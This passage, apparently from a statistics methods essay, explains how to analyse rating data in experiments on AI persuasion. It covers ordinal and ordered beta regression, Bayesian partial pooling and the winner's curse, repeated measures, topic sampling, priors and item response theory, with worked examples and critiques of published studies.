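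Suppose that the thresholds are −3 and 2 and that an AI raises η from 0 to 0.3. The share answering 0 falls from 4.7% to 3.6%, the share answering 100 rises from 11.9% to 15.4%, and the average among everyone else rises from 50 to 57.4. The overall average rises by 8.4 points, from 53.6 to 62.0. One coefficient describes both movement along the slider and changes in the shares at its ends. The model therefore assumes that the two are linked, but an AI could nudge moderate people without making anyone certain.

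The model does not treat a cluster of responses at 50 differently from responses elsewhere on the scale. Some people at 50 are neutral, others have no opinion, and others may not have touched the slider. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by requiring people to move the marker before they continue and by offering a separate "don't know" option. They can also report the share of responses at exactly 50 in each group. If the AI mostly moved people away from 50, some of them may have formed an opinion rather than changed one.

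Ordinary regression is enough to estimate an average effect in scale points. Ordered beta regression is worth the extra effort when researchers are specifically interested in the ends of the scale, for instance if they want to know whether an AI makes people certain.

### The case from human-computer interaction

Researchers who study how people use computers rely heavily on ratings and face the same choices. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, argue that the field should adopt cumulative models. They found 558 papers that mentioned questionnaires or Likert items in the 2024 proceedings of CHI, the field's leading conference, drew 100 at random, and kept the 94 that analysed ordinal data.

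Cumulative models appeared only ten times. Of 527 classifiable significance tests, 319 relied on distances between answer options. Nearly half of those, 154, were tests that researchers often choose because they seem to avoid such assumptions. The most relevant of these for persuasion studies is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, because it compares answers before and after. It ranks the differences between the two answers, so it treats a move from 1 to 3 as larger than a move from 4 to 5, which requires knowing something about the distances between options.

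The review documents inconsistent practice well, but the evidence that this inconsistency led to wrong conclusions is weaker. Syiem and Velloso reanalysed an experiment in which 102 people learned to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality under one of four conditions. The original analysis of variance found no significant differences in nine workload ratings, but the cumulative models found two, in physical demand (*p* = 0.019) and stress (*p* = 0.037).

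But each model compared three conditions with a fourth, which makes 27 comparisons across the nine ratings. If no condition had any effect, one or two p-values would still be expected to fall below 0.05. The original test was also broader, because it checked for any difference among the four conditions. For physical demand, Syiem and Velloso note that a rank-based test found no significant difference either, and they describe the disagreement between the two models' intervals as minor. The choice of model can move a result across the 5% threshold, which is a reason to choose it in advance, though this example doesn't show which result was right.

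They rightly advise reporting the thresholds as well as the coefficients, testing the assumptions, and plotting the answers. But they interpret an odds ratio of 0.303 for physical demand as "70% less likely" to give a higher rating, which confuses odds with probability. If half of the comparison group had answered above a given threshold, the other group's share would be 23%, a reduction of 54%. Reporting predicted shares would have prevented this easy mistake.

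### What the model cannot supply

An ordinal model gets no information from response options that nobody chose. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), Alavi, Wang and colleagues gave 43 people the same facts about recycling or public transport in an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. Participants then reported whether the topic had become less important to them, stayed the same or become more important. An ordinal logit model gave a coefficient of 2.22 for the chatbot relative to the essay (*p* = 0.012).

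Nobody answered "less", so there was only one threshold to estimate, and the model reduced to a comparison of two shares. In the chatbot group, 11 of 14 people answered "more", compared with 4 of 14 in the essay group. The odds ratio is (11/3)/(4/10) = 9.2, whose logarithm is 2.22. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 51. The chatbot probably did raise perceived importance more than the essay, but the interval is too wide to give a useful estimate of how much more.

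The latent scale also depends on the distribution that the researcher assumes. This choice hardly matters in the experiment with 1,000 people per group, where dividing the logit coefficient of 0.29 by the logistic distribution's SD of 1.81 gives 0.16, close to the probit coefficient of 0.15. It matters more when many people give the highest or lowest answer, as with the two films whose ranking reversed earlier. In such cases, predicted shares are safer than latent means because anyone can compare them with the observed answers.

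Finally, the standard model assumes that everyone has the same thresholds. If thresholds differ between people, random assignment keeps the comparison of shares fair, but the coefficient shrinks. Suppose latent attitudes have an SD of 1, and all of each person's thresholds shift up or down together by an amount with an SD of 0.5. These shifts add to the apparent variation in attitudes, raising the total SD to √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12. If the AI moves everyone by 0.5, the estimated coefficient is 0.5/1.12 = 0.45.

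Separate thresholds can be estimated for different groups, but this can make the estimated effect much less precise. *Ordinal Models* does this with the festival data, which came from six events. With shared thresholds and an effect that could vary by event, the difference in mood was 0.33 SD (−0.09 to 0.84). With separate thresholds for each event, it was 0.09 (−1.69 to 1.64), and the slides advise against the method. Separate thresholds for each *person* can't be estimated from a single question, because someone who answers "agree" could have either a favourable opinion or a low threshold for agreeing.

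## Bayesian models for many topics, people and persuaders

Persuasion studies often divide their data into many small groups, such as one debater's conversations or the answers about one policy. Estimates for these groups are noisy, so researchers often use Bayesian multilevel models to stabilize them. Many of the same researchers also use ordinal regression, so the two methods are easy to confuse.

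### Two separate choices

A *response model* describes how answers relate to attitudes, for instance by treating the answers as evenly spaced numbers or as ordered categories. An *estimation method* fits that model to the data. Bayesian estimation combines the data with prior assumptions to calculate how probable each possible size of an effect is. Bayesian and other methods can be used with either response model.

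Hackenburg and colleagues used Bayesian estimation with average slider scores in their British experiments on 707 issues. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with 1.59 points more persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Salvi and colleagues instead fitted an ordinal model to their debates, without Bayesian methods. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) note in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* that standard software can also fit ordinal multilevel models without Bayesian methods, although they use Bayesian software when the spread of opinions may also differ.

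*It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* (2026), a study of a tool that tracks progress towards psychosocial goals, separates the choice to use Bayesian methods from the choice of model for each outcome. All its analyses are Bayesian, but it uses an ordinal model for five-point ratings and a linear one for a continuous usability score. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a study of whether AI assistants make software harder to maintain, changes both at once. Its non-Bayesian analysis uses the mean of several ratings, while its Bayesian analysis uses an ordinal model for the individual ratings. If the two analyses disagreed, readers couldn't tell whether the difference came from the Bayesian methods or from how the ratings were modelled.

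A Bayesian model with evenly spaced scores still has the scoring problem seen in the film ratings. In the earlier false alarm, with 1,000 people per group, it would assign a probability of almost 100% to a drop in support, although the latent mean stayed the same.

Bayesian estimation also cannot fix a poor question. A narrow Bayesian interval shows only that the average answer has been estimated precisely, and a badly worded question will produce one if enough people answer it. *Recommendation-as-Experience* (2026), which measured opinions with single questions, treats narrow intervals as a substitute for evidence that the questions were reliable.

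### Priors, posteriors and partial pooling

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, which describes how plausible each value of a quantity is before the new data are considered. Combining the prior with the data gives a *posterior*, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards. A 95% credible interval contains the quantity with 95% probability if the model and the prior are sound.

In a multilevel model, the rest of the group supplies the prior for each member. Suppose that one persuader moved people by 20 points, with a standard error of 6. The persuaders in her group average 8 points, and their true effects have an SD of 2. Accepting the 20 ignores what the others reveal about plausible effects, while replacing it with 8 ignores her own results. *Partial pooling* is a compromise. The weight on her raw figure is

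between-persuader variance / (between-persuader variance + squared standard error) = 4/(4 + 36) = 0.1,

so the estimate is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2 points, with a 95% credible interval from 5.5 to 12.9. The weight depends on how much persuaders differ and how much data each one has:

| Situation | Weight on the raw 20 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.10 | 9.2 |
| Ten times as many conversations (standard error 1.9) | 0.53 | 14.3 |
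| Persuaders differ more (SD 6) | 0.50 | 14.0 |

The choice of which persuaders to group together matters too. If one were a world champion debater and the others were crowd workers, pulling her estimate towards theirs would be hard to justify.

### Why the top of a ranking is exaggerated

Suppose 100 persuaders like those in the example each get a raw estimate. The estimates will vary with an SD of √(4 + 36) = 6.3 points, mostly because of chance, and the highest will typically be about 24 points. The persuader with the highest estimate came first mainly by luck, and her true effect is probably about 9.6 points.

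Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, note that it also affects comparisons of machine learning models, and offer a non-Bayesian correction. The same exaggeration arises when researchers focus only on significant results. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, show that it is worse when studies have little chance of detecting the true effect.

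*The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* uses 23,551 results from a database of medical trials to estimate that a result just significant at the 5% level overstates the true effect by a factor of about 1.7. Dividing the stealth persuasion experiment's estimate of 0.034 SD by that factor would give 0.020 SD. This is only a rough indication, because persuasion experiments may differ from medical trials.

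Partial pooling can understate the effect of the best persuader in a ranking. The best of the 100 persuaders would have a true effect of about 13 points, but the highest pooled estimate would be only about 9.6. Each pooled estimate is a good guess about one person, but as a group the estimates vary less than the true effects. To estimate the best persuader's effect, researchers should therefore use the estimated distribution of true effects, not the highest individual estimate.

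### Did any human persuader match AI?

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in their first two experiments. They made 318 estimates for 275 people because 43 elite debaters returned after coaching that let them study the AI that had beaten them. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 points for AI.

These estimates are partially pooled, so the 9.9 is weak evidence about that particular debater. The coached debaters held about 25 conversations each. If final ratings have an SD of 20 points around the model's predictions, each debater's raw effect has a standard error of 4 points. The between-persuader SD, pooled across the classes of human persuaders, is 0.7, so the raw effect gets a weight of only 3% in each debater's estimate. The highest estimate is therefore barely above the coached debaters' average of 9.7.

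The researchers also repeated the analysis without pooling. Three of the 318 persuaders were significantly more persuasive than AI on a one-sided test at the 5% level. About 16 would pass this test by chance if everyone were exactly as persuasive as AI. This supports the conclusion that AI was generally better than the human persuaders. It is weaker evidence about exceptional individuals, because with a standard error of 4 points, someone truly 3 points better than AI would pass the test only about one time in five.

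Hackenburg and colleagues used *empirical Bayes*, which estimates the group mean and the between-persuader SD from the data and then treats them as known. A *full Bayesian* model also gives these quantities priors and carries the uncertainty about them into every estimate. In the example of the persuader with a raw effect of 20, suppose the between-persuader SD is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4. These values give estimates of 8.3, 9.2 and 11.7, which average 9.7. The posterior SD grows to 2.7, from 1.9 when the between-persuader SD is fixed at 2.

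Hackenburg and colleagues calculate that a new persuader from any of the human classes has less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding AI. For the elite debaters before coaching, the software estimated a between-persuader SD of zero, so they substituted 0.7. In a class that averages 9.7 points, the chance of exceeding AI's 13.9 is practically zero with an SD of 0.7, but 2% with an SD of 2 and 8% with an SD of 3. Data from 43 debaters could hardly rule out an SD of 2. Persuaders who rival AI are probably rare, but "less than 0.1%" is too precise an estimate of how rare.

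### Several answers from the same person

Ten answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of ten people. Suppose that 100 people talk with an AI, 100 people are in a control group, and everyone rates ten topics. Attitude changes have an SD of 20 points, and two changes by the same person correlate at 0.3. If *m* is the number of answers per person and ρ their correlation, treating the answers as independent makes the variance too small by a factor of

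1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7.

| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval for an effect of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 independent answers | 0.9 | 1.2 to 4.8 |
| Ten answers from each of 200 people | 1.7 | −0.4 to 6.4 |

Apparent evidence for an effect can disappear once the analysis accounts for repeated measurements from the same person. A multilevel model does this by giving each person their own intercept, which represents a tendency to change more or less than others. *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of AI tutors, used hierarchical regressions because the same people rated each system several times.

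The formula applies when each person stays in one group. If the same person talks with both a persuasive AI and a neutral one, her general tendencies largely cancel out, and treating her answers as unrelated can make the interval too wide. The experiments with elite debaters partly used this design, and the three on attitudes included 16,088 conversations from 4,055 people. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each persuader and each participant a separate intercept. They also adjusted for how many earlier conversations each participant had had, and AI's advantage held in participants' first sessions.

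Two people who debate each other aren't independent either. A lively debate might move both, or a confident speaker might move her opponent while becoming surer of her own view. With 150 debates and 300 answers, a correlation of 0.2 between opponents makes the standard error of the average 10% larger than it would be if they were independent, and a correlation of −0.2 makes it 11% smaller. An intercept for each debate can represent a positive correlation, but a negative one needs a model that lets the two errors correlate directly.

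### Topics as a sample

Most studies cover only a few topics, but readers often want to know about political persuasion in general. Clifford and Rainey (2025), in *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments*, calculate how misleading a single-topic result can be. They use an experiment in which people learned a party's position on a policy and then gave their own opinion on a seven-point scale. The standard deviation of the effect across policies was 0.18 points.

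With 1,000 people, the standard error for one policy is 0.118. The standard error for the typical effect, averaged over the whole population of policies, is √(0.118² + 0.18²) = 0.215. The usual 95% interval is therefore 55% as wide as it should be and contains the typical effect 72% of the time. With 3,000 people, its coverage falls to 51%, because adding people makes the estimate for the chosen policy more precise but doesn't make that policy more typical.

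Clifford and Rainey recommend drawing topics at random, running the same experiment on each, and combining the results in a multilevel model. They also defend single-topic experiments as an efficient way to show that an effect exists, especially if researchers choose a topic on which they expect a large effect. The basic income experiment may be such a case, since few Americans have firm views on that policy. Its interval of 0.31 to 0.41 SD for one overt conversation is a fair estimate for basic income, and would be the right one for a referendum campaign on that policy, but it is much less informative about abortion or immigration.

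Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, an earlier version of the single-message study of 25,982 Americans, estimated how much persuasion varied from several sources:

| Source of variation | SD of the effect, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Individual messages | 3.42 | 2.86 to 3.98 |
| Political issues | 2.32 | 1.21 to 4.41 |
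| AI models, beyond differences in size | 0.98 | 0.11 to 1.77 |

The average effect was 5.77 points (4.07 to 7.48). With only ten issues, variation between issues alone contributes a standard error of 2.32/√10 = 0.73 points, which accounts for roughly 70% of the variance behind that interval. Narrowing the interval would therefore require more issues, because adding participants would barely help. For a new issue of the same kind, the effect of an average-sized model could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 11 points.

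The model also had to allow for shared control groups. Every message on an issue was compared with the same control group, so if that group happened to give low ratings, all the messages on that issue would look more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues included the resulting correlations in their analysis.

To generalise to new issues, a model needs to let the AI's effect vary by issue. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* gave each issue its own intercept, which lets some issues be more popular than others but assumes that the AI has the same effect on all of them. As a partial check, the researchers repeated the analysis with each issue left out in turn. This can show whether one unusual issue drives the result, but not how the AI would perform on issues outside the study.

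The intervals from the experiments with elite debaters apply only to the ten issues tested, because the analysis treated those issues as fixed. AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the issues, which suggests an SD between issues of at most about 2 points. Allowing for that variation would widen the interval for AI's lead over elite debaters from 3.1 to 6.1 points to about 2.7 to 6.5. The wider interval is still above zero, but debaters chose the issues for their own purposes, and no calculation can correct for the lack of a random sample.

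### Choosing and checking priors

An ordinal model needs priors for both its thresholds and its effects. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025), a study of how acceptable people find certain misleading sentences, used normal priors with a mean of 0 and an SD of 2 for both. To test whether such priors suit a persuasion study, researchers can easily run a *prior predictive check*, in which they simulate answers from the priors alone and see whether they look plausible.

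For a logit model of a five-option question, typical thresholds from this prior give answer shares of about 11%, 24%, 29%, 24% and 11%, which is reasonable. But the same prior is far too wide for an AI's effect, because it implies a 62% chance that one conversation would move support from 50% to above 73% or below 27%. Reducing the SD to 0.5 cuts that chance to 5%.

Researchers can also base priors on earlier studies. In *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications*, Campos and Adorno (2024) report experiments with a virtual agent and a robot, and offer Bayesian estimates that others can use to set priors. Because published effects may be exaggerated, a prior built from them should usually be more cautious than their average.

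*The shrinkage trilogy* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, criticises the habit of putting priors on the differences between groups but not on the main effect. When the data are noisy, a prior on the main effect can prevent an extreme estimate. But a prior that is too strong can hide a real effect. In an article on default priors, van Zwet advises choosing the degree of shrinkage carefully.

### The probability that an effect is large enough to matter

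In *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) discuss a safety threshold of 25% correct answers on a test. It makes little sense to call a model that scores 24.9% harmless and one that scores 25.1% risky. They recommend basing decisions on probabilities, which a posterior distribution gives directly.

For the invented experiment with 1,000 people per group, suppose that a regulator decided in advance that a rise of 0.1 points on the five-point scale would matter. The observed rise was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.061:

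| Prior for the effect | Estimate | Chance it exceeds 0.1 | Chance it exceeds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.22 | 98% | 63% |
| Normal, mean 0, SD 0.3 | 0.21 | 97% | 57% |
| Normal, mean 0, SD 0.1 | 0.16 | 88% | 22% |

The AI probably passes the regulator's threshold under all three priors, but the probability that it raised support by more than 0.2 depends heavily on the prior. The last prior would suit a chatbot that mentions a policy in passing. It would be too sceptical for a direct argument, since one overt conversation about basic income moved people by 0.49 points.

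To compare two AI models, researchers should calculate the posterior for the difference in their persuasive effects. Luettgau and colleagues suggest inferring a difference when two credible intervals don't overlap, but that rule is too strict. If two independent estimates are 8 and 12 points, each with a posterior SD of 1.2, their intervals overlap, yet there is a 99% probability that the second model is more persuasive.

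### Objections and replies

Critics object that researchers can choose a prior to get the answer they want. The best safeguard is to specify the prior in advance and also report the results under several others, as in the table. With four times as many people and the same observed rise, even the most sceptical prior in the table would give an estimate of 0.20 instead of 0.16.

Bayesian models also take more work to fit and check. The software usually draws thousands of samples from the posterior in several separate runs, called chains, and researchers check whether the chains agree. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), a study of AI-written messages, the linear models failed such checks and the ordinal models passed, so the paper reports only the ordinal results. Agreement shows that the calculation worked, but chains can agree even when the response model is wrong. For a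 large experiment with one answer per person and one average effect, a simple regression gives nearly the same answer with much less effort.

The hardest cases have very few groups. Data from three topics provide little information about how much effects vary between topics, so the prior for that variation largely determines the interval for the typical effect. A non-Bayesian model may estimate the variation as zero and produce an interval that is far too narrow. The Bayesian interval at least reflects the uncertainty, but researchers with only three topics may do better to report each topic's effect separately and make no claims about other topics.

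## Combining several questions with item response theory

Researchers often ask several questions about one attitude because a single answer is noisy. The simplest way to combine the answers is to average them. Item response theory (IRT) combines them with a model in which each question has its own thresholds.

### Reliability and the size of an effect

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in attitude. If one question has a reliability of 0.6, the other 40% of the variation is noise. The average of *m* comparable questions has a reliability of

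0.6*m*/(1 + 0.6(*m* − 1)),

which is 1.8/2.2 = 0.82 for three questions.

Noise doesn't bias a difference between groups in scale points, but it inflates the SD that a standardised effect is divided by. The effect that researchers see is the true effect, in SDs of the latent attitude, multiplied by the square root of the reliability. For a true effect of 0.40 SD:

| Questions | Reliability | Effect reported |
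|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.31 SD |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.36 SD |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.38 SD |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.39 SD |

Two studies could therefore report effects of 0.31 and 0.36 SD even though the AI was equally persuasive in both. Dividing each effect by the square root of the attitude measure's reliability in that study gives 0.40 SD for both. The standard errors grow in the same proportion, so the correction doesn't make a result more statistically significant.

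Extra questions also make a study more precise. In this example, a study with one question needs 1.4 times as many people as a study with three. The advantage grows when researchers ask the same questions before and after the conversation and adjust for the first answers. If the before and after attitudes themselves correlate at 0.95 and the noise is independent each time, the study with one question needs 2.3 times as many people.

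Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, work out how best to spend an extra $5,000 on an experiment with 500 people and one question, when each new question costs $1,000 and each new participant $10. With a reliability of 0.75, the best use is one more question and 400 more people. With a reliability of 0.4, it is two more questions and 300 more people. Adding a question to an online experiment usually costs much less. Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Four Years in Review*, put the time to answer a rating item at two to three seconds, so asking 1,000 people one more question takes less than an hour of their combined time.

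### What an average takes for granted

Averaging the answers gives every question the same weight and treats a step on one question's response scale as equal to a step on another's. The average is a meaningful measure of one attitude only if all the questions measure that attitude.

Researchers often check the last assumption with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how strongly the answers correlate. Schrum and colleagues give 0.7 as the usual minimum and recommend at least four questions. They warn that alpha rises with the number of questions. Twenty questions that correlate at only 0.15 have an alpha of 0.78, although they may have little in common. Factor analysis is a better check because it estimates how many attitudes lie behind the answers.

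Questions can share a bias towards agreement as well as a ceiling. Schrum and colleagues cite a study in which 60% of people agreed with a statement and 60% agreed when the researchers reworded it to mean the opposite. If every statement in an index supports the policy, people who tend to agree with anything will look like supporters. Random assignment spreads such people across both groups, so they add noise to the comparison rather than bias, unless the conversation makes people more likely to agree with statements in general. Mixing positive and negative statements helps, but negative wording confuses some people.

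It can be unclear whether an effect on an index is reported in SDs of the index or of a single question. If three standardised questions correlate at 0.6, their average has an SD of only 0.86, so the 0.31 rise in the example above is 0.36 SD of the index. Velez and colleagues reported that one overt conversation about basic income had an effect of 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points, which makes one SD about 1.36 points. That is typical of a single five-point question, so they may have used SDs of a question. If they did, and their questions also correlate at 0.6, the effect would be about 0.42 SD of the index.

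### The graded response model

The best-known IRT model for ratings is the graded response model, which the psychologist Fumiko Samejima introduced in 1969. For each question,

P(answer at or above *k*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b**k*))).

- θ is the person's latent attitude, which is the same for every question. Researchers can fix its scale by giving the control group a mean of 0 and an SD of 1.
- *b**k* is the threshold for option *k*. Someone whose attitude is exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance of answering *k* or higher. A question with five options has four thresholds, *b*2 to *b*5.
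- *a* is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates people on either side of a threshold. Someone half a unit above a threshold has a 73% chance of answering at or above that option if *a* is 2, but only a 56% chance if *a* is 0.5. Ambiguous questions tend to have a low *a*.

An item response model with only one question is the ordinal logit model in different notation. When there are several questions, the pattern of answers shows which ones are hard to endorse and which ones yield mostly noise.

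### Three statements about a congestion charge

Suppose a survey asks people how far they agree with three statements about charging drivers to enter a city centre:

- Easy to endorse: "Cities should be allowed to try a charge."
- Middle: "My city should introduce a charge."
- Hard: "My city should charge every driver £20 a day, without exceptions."

Let *a* be 2 for all three. The four thresholds run from −2.5 to −1 for the easy statement, from −0.75 to 0.75 for the middle one and from 1 to 2.5 for the hard one, in steps of 0.5. The model then predicts these average answers:

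| Person | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm opponent (θ = −2) | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Undecided (θ = 0) | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Firm supporter (θ = 2) | 5.0 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

The easy statement distinguishes firm opponents from mild ones but is of little use among supporters, nearly all of whom strongly agree with it. The hard statement does the reverse. The middle statement is best for undecided people.

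Researchers can estimate θ from all three answers with a standard error of about 0.7 for an undecided person and 0.8 for a firm opponent or supporter. Using three rewordings of the middle statement instead would reduce the error to 0.5 for undecided people but raise it to 1.1 for firm opponents and supporters. All of these errors are too large for researchers to learn much about one person, but comparing large groups doesn't require precise individual estimates.

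The choice of questions also affects who seems easiest to persuade. Suppose an AI raises everyone's θ by 0.5:

| Starting attitude | Rise in the average of the three statements | Rise with three rewordings of the middle one |
|---|---|---|
| Firm opponent | 0.32 points | 0.18 points |
| Undecided | 0.37 points | 0.74 points |
| Firm supporter | 0.25 points | 0.07 points |

The AI looks ten times as effective with undecided people as with firm supporters when researchers use the rewordings, but only 1.5 times as effective when they use the varied statements. A graded response model would estimate the same rise of 0.5 for all three types of people if its assumptions hold. But most of the improvement comes from asking varied questions, and researchers get that even if they only average the answers.

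### Estimating the AI's effect inside the model

Researchers can estimate the AI's effect together with the questions' parameters by adding one line to the model:

θ = β × AI + individual differences,

where AI is again 1 for people who talked with the AI and 0 for the control group. The effect β is then in SDs of the latent attitude, without the noise in the answers.

Estimating a score for each person first and comparing the groups' average scores afterwards can understate the effect. Common scoring methods pull each noisy score towards the average of everyone, much as partial pooling does. If the scoring model ignores who talked with the AI, this pulls the two groups towards each other. With a true effect of 0.40 and a reliability of 0.82, the gap between the average scores shrinks to about 0.33. Dividing this gap by the SD of the scores, which has also shrunk, gives 0.36, the same as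 using a plain average of the three questions.

In *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference*, Gilbert (2025) compared these approaches on 18,000 simulated datasets, each with 500 people and ten questions. When the treatment had an effect, both plain sum scores and scores with a different weight for each question understated it, while models that estimated the effect in one step did not. Dividing the sum score's effect by the square root of the score's reliability corrected the understatement. The choice of weights hardly mattered.

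Gilbert then analysed ten datasets from randomised trials in education, economics and other fields. After the correction, the methods mostly agreed, except on a survey of parenting beliefs in China with a reliability of 0.43, where equal weights gave a positive estimate and unequal weights a negative one. Another dataset had nine questions about pro-government attitudes in Afghanistan, but they were much less reliable than the three in the example. Their reliability was only 0.49, so without the correction any standardised effect would look 30% too small.

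For a single average effect, a corrected average is usually about as good as IRT and much simpler. It also avoids some of IRT's assumptions. In *Causal Inference with Latent Outcomes*, Stoetzer, Zhou and Steenbergen (2024) proposed a hierarchical IRT model for experiments. According to Fu and Green, this model assumes that the treatment affects everyone equally. They simulated five questions and a treatment that raised everyone's latent attitude by 2 SD, and the model recovered the effect. When they let the effect vary between people around the same average, the model's estimates became substantially biased.

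The added variation raised the treatment group's SD from 1 to about 1.4, but the model assumed that both groups had the same spread. Unequal spreads also caused the false alarms and reversals in average scores, so IRT doesn't remove that problem automatically. An effect of 2 SD is far larger than any that one conversation with an AI has produced, so the bias in a realistic study may be much smaller. A model can let the spread differ between the groups. *Causal Parameter Moderation* (2026), a paper on latent outcomes, points out that a treatment can change the spread of attitudes and the parameters of the questions as well as the average attitude.

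### Comparing studies that asked different questions

IRT gives two studies a common scale only if they share some questions or make strong assumptions about the people who took part. Fu and Green (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects on Latent Outcomes*, simulated pairs of studies with 800 people each and the same true effect of 0.80. Both studies asked the same first question but used different second and third ones. The researchers combined the answers in four ways:

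| Method | Average gap between the two estimates | How often a test wrongly found different effects |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components (weights that maximise the index's variance) | 0.256 | 24.7% |
| Inverse covariance weighting (less weight for overlapping questions) | 0.366 | 100% |
| Linear rescaling to the shared question | 0.072 | 1.2% |
| Flexible rescaling to the shared question | 0.004 | 0.6% |

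The two rescaling methods express every question in the units of the shared one. For instance, if the second question typically moves 1.5 points when the first moves 1, the linear method divides the second by 1.5. Fu and Green designed the simulation with curved relationships between questions, which favours the flexible method. They still advise starting with the linear method, because the flexible one is less stable and needs more data.

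AI companies and academic researchers could make their results easier to compare by including one identical question on each topic. But rescaling doesn't determine how far apart that question's options are. The flexible method assumes that the average answer to the shared question rises in equal steps with the attitude, the same assumption that critics of average scores reject, so a shared question with only five options would be a poor choice.

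### When a treatment moves some questions more than others

So far, we have assumed that the AI affects answers only by changing one underlying attitude. But an AI that argues about the cost of a congestion charge may change only people's answers about cost.

Medical trials offer a clear example of a treatment affecting some items on a scale more than others. In *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) pooled data on 5,313 patients from 24 randomised trials of these common antidepressants, using scores on a 17-item depression scale. Their model gave each item its own treatment effect, drawn from a distribution whose mean and SD they estimated.

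The average effect was −0.20 on the log-odds scale, where a negative number means less severe symptoms, but the standard deviation of the effect across items was 0.18, almost as large. The effect averaged −0.38 on six items that earlier researchers had singled out as a purer measure of depression, and −0.11 on the other eleven. The drugs therefore look more than three times as effective on the six-item scale as on the remaining items, in the same patients. This may be partly because SSRIs can cause insomnia and loss of appetite, which the full scale counts as symptoms of depression.

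Allowing the effects to vary across items raised the standard error of the average effect from 0.027 to 0.052. The 95% prediction interval for a similar new item ran from −0.58 to 0.17, so the drugs might make some symptoms worse. The larger standard error is appropriate for a claim about depression in general, because another scale would cover other symptoms. The smaller one is enough for a claim about these 17 items only. Researchers studying AI persuasion face the same choice when they generalise from three questions about a policy to "support for the policy".

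Uneven effects can also create false differences between people. Suppose an AI lowers the thresholds of the easy statement about the congestion charge by 0.5 and changes nothing else. The average of the three answers rises by 0.25 points among firm opponents, 0.04 among undecided people and almost nothing among firm supporters. Researchers would conclude that the AI works best on opponents, even though it lowered the thresholds by the same amount for everyone.

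Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues show in *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects* that summary scores alone can't separate effects that depend on the person from effects that depend on the question. In a trial of a reading programme for second-grade pupils, the effect seemed to depend on the pupils' earlier ability. An analysis of the individual questions traced this pattern to a difference in the programme's effect between easier and harder questions.

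It is unknown how common such effects are in AI persuasion. In *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024) examined 75 datasets containing 5.8 million answers from 48 randomised trials in education, economics and health. They found that treatment effects varied between questions in ways that a single score would hide. They list several possible causes: a treatment may address only part of what the questions cover, help people guess which answer the researcher wants, or change how people interpret the questions.

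### Differential item functioning

A question shows *differential item functioning* when people in different groups answer it differently despite having the same latent attitude. In a persuasion experiment, the groups are the people who talked with the AI and the people who didn't. If the AI lowers a question's thresholds, people at every level of the attitude become more likely to endorse it. If the AI changes *a*, the effect on people's answers depends on their attitude.

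The basic income experiment shows how this could happen. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to always explain what a universal basic income is before naming it. Someone who had thought that only poor people would receive the money might then give a different answer because the question now means something else to her. Velez and colleagues reduced this risk by defining the policy in the question they asked every week. Their third question doesn't mention basic income by name, so it would be useful to check whether the effect on that question differs from the effects on the other two.

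To test for differential item functioning, researchers can fit the IRT model twice. The first version gives each question the same parameters in both groups and lets only the attitudes differ. The second version also lets one question have its own *a* and thresholds in the AI group, while the others anchor the scale. For a question with five options, this adds five parameters, and a likelihood-ratio test shows whether they improve the fit by more than chance would. Researchers then repeat the test for the other questions and correct for the number of tests. They should report the size of each difference as well as its significance.

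The test cannot always distinguish a change in attitude from a change in how people answer particular questions. Suppose the AI's effects on three questions are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The attitude may have risen by 0.2, with an extra 0.6 on the third question, or it may have risen by 0.8, with something holding back the answers to the first two. The data fit both explanations equally well, so researchers must decide which questions to trust as anchors. If the AI makes people readier to agree with all three questions by the same amount, the test detects nothing, because, as Gilbert notes, this is statistically equivalent to a real change in the latent attitude.

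A model with a single effect would estimate a rise of roughly 0.4 for these three questions. That is a reasonable average, but it is misleading because no question moved by 0.4 and the AI may have changed only one specific belief. Reporting the effect on each question as well takes one extra table and no IRT.

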